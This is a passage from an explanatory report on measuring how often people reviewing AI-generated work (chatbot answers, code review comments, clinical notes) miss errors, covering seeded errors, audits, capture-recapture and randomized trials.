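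In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, after talking to a chatbot. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, but the difference was not significant. Neither group was more accurate than the AI, which was right 75 percent of the time. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped people on the questions the AI had got wrong.

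Each of the 192 participants received one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. About 62 percent missed it, even though people spent about seven minutes per question and had instructions on how to cross-examine the chatbot. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, and half also got a list of points to check, also written by GPT-4. Experts thought the list for each wrong answer included at least one point that was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Yet people with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for people without it. Both groups could have done as well by accepting every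 answer GPT-4 gave. Researching the questions also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The original gain may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That would be a sensible strategy for a physician who remembers the visit, but it depends on the reviewer's own knowledge rather than skill in questioning an AI.

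### AI code reviewers

In the experiments, the questions had known answers, and participants were supposed to read the AI's arguments or critiques and usually had plenty of time. When a developer reviews a pull request at work, colleagues may disagree about whether the change is good, the developer can scroll past the AI's comments, and other pull requests may be waiting.

Newman, Bird and colleagues, in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, after interviewing 24 others. Of those asked about using AI for review, 78 percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 percent said it had made them worse. Sixty-eight percent said it had made reviewing faster and 11 percent said slower. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up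 with pull requests than those who didn't, probably because people with long queues are more likely to turn to AI.

Developers may think their reviews have improved and still miss as many errors. Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice could make people more confident and less accurate at the same time. In another part of the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47 percent said they now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 19 percent said less often. Both sets of answers can be true, because AI may make a review better than it would have been without AI, while the growing volume of code leaves less time for each one.

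The developers also had doubts about the help. After relying on AI, 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient, and 54 percent said that the AI's comments missed an important issue at least half the time. They could only know this if a person or a test had found errors that the AI missed.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, analysed 3,109 pull requests with review comments in public projects. Most had no formal verdict, and among those, projects merged 45 percent of the pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68 percent of those that only people had commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't replace people. That may be right, but the merge rate would also be lower if AI reviewers found more errors, or if maintainers lost interest in some changes and neither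 commented on them nor merged them.

They also classified the AI comments on 98 abandoned pull requests, partly by searching for words that indicate a significant problem. In 60 percent of these pull requests, at most 30 percent of the comments counted as useful. They didn't classify comments on merged pull requests in the same way, so this result can't show that poor comments caused the abandonment.

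How often developers act on AI comments varies widely. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an analysis in which developers addressed 60 percent of human comments but between 0.9 and 19.2 percent of those from AI reviewers. RDEL's *How do AI code reviews impact engineering teams?* describes a ten-month study at Beko, an electronics company, where 238 developers had access to a reviewer based on GPT-4 and implemented 73.8 percent of its comments. Pull requests there took over eight hours on average to close, up from under six. Different tools, company rules or ways of counting could explain the gap.

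Even the higher figure does not measure errors caught, because acting on a comment may mean fixing a serious bug or renaming a variable, and it can make the code worse. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed said that people had introduced new problems by following AI comments that seemed plausible but made no sense.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch more

With an AI reviewer, errors can escape in two ways. The person may ignore a correct warning, or may fail to find an error that the AI didn't mention. So

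miss rate = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − k)

where a is the share of errors that the AI points out, u is the share of those warnings that the person acts on, and k is the share of the remaining errors that the person finds. Suppose a developer working alone catches half of all errors, and an AI reviewer points out 60 percent of them.

| What the developer does | u | k | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
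| Works without AI | – | – | 50% |
| Uses the warnings and searches as hard as before | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| Uses the warnings but hardly searches | 80% | 10% | 48% |
| Ignores half the warnings and hardly searches | 50% | 10% | 66% |

The same AI reviewer could therefore prevent a third of the missed errors, make almost no difference or make things worse. In experiments, u is probably high because participants have little to do besides consider the critique. There is less evidence about k. The contractors who seldom added to the model's critiques may have stopped searching, or the remaining errors may have been too hard for them to find.

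A company could test this by having an AI review every code change and randomizing when developers see its comments. Developers would see the comments from the start on half of the changes, and only after submitting their own on the other half. Every change would still get both kinds of review before anyone merged it. With an independent list of the errors in each change, researchers could then compare what share of the AI's missed errors the developers caught in each half. They would also need to record false alarms and time. If checking the AI's comments takes ten minutes, developers might have caught as many errors by spending ten more minutes on the code.

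This comparison would probably underestimate the effect of AI comments on how hard people search. Developers who know that an AI review is coming may search less carefully from the start. Some would also consult another AI before submitting their own comments, since 82 percent of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues had already used AI for review.

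## How can checking be measured in live work?

An organisation can count the errors its reviewers catch, but to calculate the miss rate it also needs to count the errors they let through, and it has no record of those. Adding more reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, some by people and some by language models, about which papers belonged in a research review. Of the 316 papers that qualified, seven were selected in only one of the nine sets. The researchers could not count the papers that everyone had missed, because they confirmed eligibility only for papers that one of the original screenings had put forward.

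An organisation can estimate what reviewers miss in four main ways. It can plant errors, compare drafts with final versions, have two people check the same work, or introduce a new tool or rule at random.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known error that someone places among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have used a similar method for over 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator's plans for threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of guns and other threats to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

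*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a fictional threat to 2.9 percent of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspected the bag further.

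Each screener's hit rate is partly luck, because some fictional threats are harder to see than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It rises with the length of the test:

r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

where r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test k times as long. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90 percent. By the formula, 200 would give 0.82, and reaching 0.9 would take almost 400. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person.

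At the airport's rate, a physician who signs 30 AI-drafted notes a day would need about 115 working days to see 100 seeded errors. A department of 20 such physicians would see 100 between them in six days. Seeding is therefore much better suited to measuring a department than an individual.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found these in 79 percent of nearly 1,200 tests, and those who caught more of the fictional threats were more likely to find the real ones. But screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real ones, so their scores on fictional threats were better evidence of who was good at the job than of how many real threats got through.

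One reason may be that many fictional threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of the images and judged 34 percent to have a visible flaw or show an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Familiarity with the images may also help screeners detect the threats. Hit rates rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, either because screeners improved or because they had seen the same pictures before.

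Seeded errors in AI outputs could be too easy to find, for similar reasons. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites an argument that seeded software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Suppose a company plants 20 errors in its code, and reviewers find 16 of them along with 8 real errors. If reviewers find real errors at the same 80 percent rate, the code had 10 real errors and reviewers missed 2. If they find only 40 percent of real errors, the code had 20 real errors and reviewers missed 12.

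Seeding can also change how people check, because it makes errors seem more common. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether this could improve cancer screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. Chen and Howe simulated this system and an alternative in which one person read each image but also saw many extra images, all containing a target. Each reader had about the same workload in both systems. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. The participants, mostly undergraduates, knew the extra images had been added.

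When the targets were letters, there was only weak evidence that the extra images improved d′, the measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets. When the targets were blurred discs that looked more like tumours, there was no sign of improvement. People found more of the discs, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The experiments were small and the comparison was with double reading, so inserted cases might still help a single reader. Chen and Howe also cite studies in which bursts of frequent targets did improve d′ among baggage screeners and specialists who examine cells.

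Planting many errors can make reviewers more willing to flag outputs, so the miss rate may rise again when the planting stops. An organisation should plant errors sparingly and also record how often reviewers flag correct outputs. The airport's data had no usable false alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

Safety is a bigger obstacle in medicine than at airports. A screener who misses a fictional gun lets nothing dangerous through, but a fictional dose in a real patient's note could reach a pharmacist. Software could restore the correct dose when the physician signs, though by then the physician may have acted on the wrong one. Evans and colleagues used fictitious patients for their inserted mammograms, but physicians reading a fictitious visit note would notice that they had never seen the patient. Seeding errors is easier where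 approval has no immediate effect, as when a company can hold back a code change after a reviewer approves it. Elsewhere, an organisation may have to plant only harmless errors, and how often reviewers catch those would be weak evidence of how often they catch dangerous ones.

### Comparing drafts with signed versions

An organisation can measure checking without planting errors if it keeps a source to compare drafts against, such as a recording of the visit. An auditor can then see which of the draft's errors remain after signing, as researchers did with the dictated notes. The auditor should also look for any new errors introduced during editing.

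An audit's result depends heavily on what the auditor counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to examine. Two AI models then tried to refute each of those, and a third settled disagreements. They upheld 618 errors, and 31.3 percent of the notes contained at least one of these.

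The researchers then compared different standards on 115 of the notes. For the strict standard, they told a model to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. For the lenient one, they told it to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

| Who judged, and how | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
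| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Between 28 and 97 percent of the same notes were faulty, depending on the standard. Clinicians' opinions don't settle which figure is right. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples of possible errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. One judged 20 of 21 upheld errors genuine and the other 12 of 12, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples genuine. Their standard may be closer to the lenient one, or, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians asked to check a flag may tend to accept it.

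The audit measured errors in drafts that nobody had signed, so it provides no miss rate for clinicians. A miss rate would also depend on what the auditor counts as an error. Suppose an auditor with a narrow definition finds 40 errors in a hospital's drafts, and 10 of them remain after signing, a miss rate of 25 percent. An auditor with a broader definition finds the same 40 plus 300 smaller problems, 240 of which remain. The miss rate is then 74 percent for the same physicians and notes. Comparisons between hospitals or years are meaningful only if the auditors use the same standard. Ideally, the auditors also wouldn't know which version is the draft.

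Omissions need their own rule, because a fact missing from the section where a reader would look for it may appear elsewhere in the note. When Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 omissions that the models had rejected, this was the reason for 10 of the rejections. A recording is also an incomplete source. If a physician adds to the note a rash that they saw but didn't mention aloud, an auditor who has only the recording may count the correct addition as an error.

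### When the answer key is wrong

A clear standard doesn't help if the expert applying it makes a mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, using reference solutions from the specialists who contributed the problems. Several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed wrong at first, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

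Mistakes in the answer key distort the measured miss rate most when AI errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a reviewer catches 15 of them and passes all the correct outputs. The true miss rate is 25 percent. If the key wrongly marks just 10 correct outputs as faulty, the reviewer appears to have missed 15 of 30 errors, or 50 percent. As the AI system improves, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of the apparent errors.

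Rechecking every disagreement between the reviewer and the key would fix this example, but it would miss cases where both are wrong in the same way. This risk was small for Chandra and colleagues because their answers were hard to guess, so an agent was unlikely to match a wrong solution by chance. The risk is much larger when the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "faulty". Experts should therefore also recheck a random sample of the outputs on which the reviewer and the key agree.

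### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Researchers began using this method, called capture-recapture, for software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). Two reviewers check the same work without seeing each other's findings. The estimated number of errors is

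N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors that each reviewer found and m is the number that both found. If they found 30 and 24 errors with 18 in common, N is 40. The reasoning is that the second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60 percent. If the second reviewer also found 60 percent of all errors, the 24 they found imply a total of 40. Together the two found 36 different errors, so about 4 escaped both. The first reviewer's miss rate was 25 percent and the second's was 40 percent.

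This works only if the errors one reviewer found are no easier than the rest for the other to find. In practice, reviewers tend to notice the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. If there were another 20 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, none of the three counts would change, and the formula would still give 40 errors and 4 escapes instead of the true 60 and 24.

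The bias can be serious even when reviewers can find every type of error. In the paediatric emergency trial, clinicians missed 18 percent of the 22 unsupported additions and 73 percent of the 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. Two independent reviewers with those miss rates would each find about 24 of the 44 errors, with about 16 in common. The formula would give a total of about 35, which would imply that 4 errors had escaped both reviewers, but the true number would be about 12.

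Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on documents with known defects that software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates and proposes a correction based on past experience.

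The estimate can be too high if the reviewers divide the work. If one concentrates on doses and the other on the patient's history, they will find few of the same errors, and this small overlap will inflate the formula's estimate of undiscovered errors. But when two people review in the same way, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

### Introducing a tool or rule at random

An organisation may be able to tell whether a change improves checking without knowing the total number of errors. It can randomly choose which teams get a new tool or review rule first, then have auditors look for escaped errors in both groups. If the auditors find only half of the escaped errors in each group, the ratio between the two counts will still be right.

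That stops being true if the change affects which errors reviewers miss. If a tool highlights obvious errors and auditors also find mainly obvious ones, the tool could seem to have removed nearly all the errors even though the hard ones remain, unnoticed by both reviewers and auditors.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run studies, nearly all randomized trials, of how AI affects people's performance. An AI system can change during a trial without the researchers knowing. One expert said a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its study, and the earlier version was no longer available. People in the comparison group may use AI on their own, and people with the tool may share what they learn with colleagues who don't have it. Participants usually know whether they have the tool, so their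 expectations can affect the result, although the people who judge the outcomes need not know who had it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version, monitoring whether people follow the trial's rules, and accounting for spillovers when choosing groups. For example, if colleagues influence one another's reviews, researchers should randomize whole teams instead of individuals. A company that doesn't want to delay a useful update until the trial ends can update the model for everyone at once, but the trial will then measure the effect of a changing system.

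Detecting a change in rare errors requires a large trial. Auditors would need to check about 2,300 outputs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1 percent in the share of approved outputs that are faulty, at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need about 3,900 at the 0.5 percent level that the guidelines set for new causal claims, and more if they randomized teams. Seeding errors could make a trial much smaller. At the 5 percent level, about 385 seeded errors per group would be enough to detect a fall in the miss rate from 50 to 40 percent.

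One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often introduce new products in phases anyway. Choosing by lottery which teams go first gives the company a randomized comparison at little extra cost. If the most enthusiastic teams go first instead, any difference may be due to their enthusiasm.

### Carrying a miss rate to a new setting

Sometimes an organisation has a miss rate from a lab study or another workplace and wants to know what to expect from its own reviewers. The overall figure may not apply, because the mix of errors differs. If the study reports a miss rate for each type of error, the organisation can reweight them:

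overall miss rate = Σ (miss rate for each error type × that type's share of all errors)

To find the shares, experts need to list the errors in a random sample of the organisation's AI outputs before anyone edits them. The formula, applied to the emergency trial's two miss rates, gives the earlier estimates of about 24 percent for a 90/10 mix of additions and abbreviations and 67 percent for a 10/90 mix. Both estimates are imprecise because the trial had only 22 errors of each type. The 24 percent could easily be anywhere from about 10 to 40 percent.

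The sample has to be random, or the experts have to correct for how they chose it. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of language models found major errors in 6.9 percent of 3,000 translated passages, but the researchers had deliberately included many risky ones. The rate was 28 percent in the 500 riskiest passages and about 2.7 percent in the rest. If passages as risky as those 500 made up only 2 percent of a collection, and the others were like the rest of the sample, the collection's error rate would be about 3.2 percent, less than half the sample's rate.

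Converting a miss rate into escaped errors also requires the base rate. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which concerns automatic selection of AI answers for review, gives a formula that also works for a person who holds back every output they flag:

share of released outputs that are faulty = base rate × miss rate / (1 − share held back)

If 2 percent of outputs are faulty, and reviewers miss 24 percent of those and hold back 5 percent of all outputs, about 0.5 percent of released outputs are faulty. If 20 percent of outputs are faulty and reviewers hold back 20 percent of all outputs, the figure is 6 percent, although reviewers miss the same share of faulty outputs.

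Reweighting assumes the miss rate within each type of error stays the same in the new setting. It corrects for a different mix of errors, but not for reviewers who are more hurried, know less about the patient or see errors less often. The types may also be too broad. A wrong abbreviation that turns "room air" into "right arm" might be much easier to notice in one hospital's notes than in another's.

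An organisation can test the assumption by measuring the miss rate in one department, either with seeded errors or by comparing drafts with signed notes, and checking it against the reweighted prediction. If the prediction is 24 percent but reviewers miss 50 percent, and the gap is too large to be chance, the mix of errors can't explain it. The organisation would then need to find out whether its reviewers have less time or information, or face harder errors of the same types.
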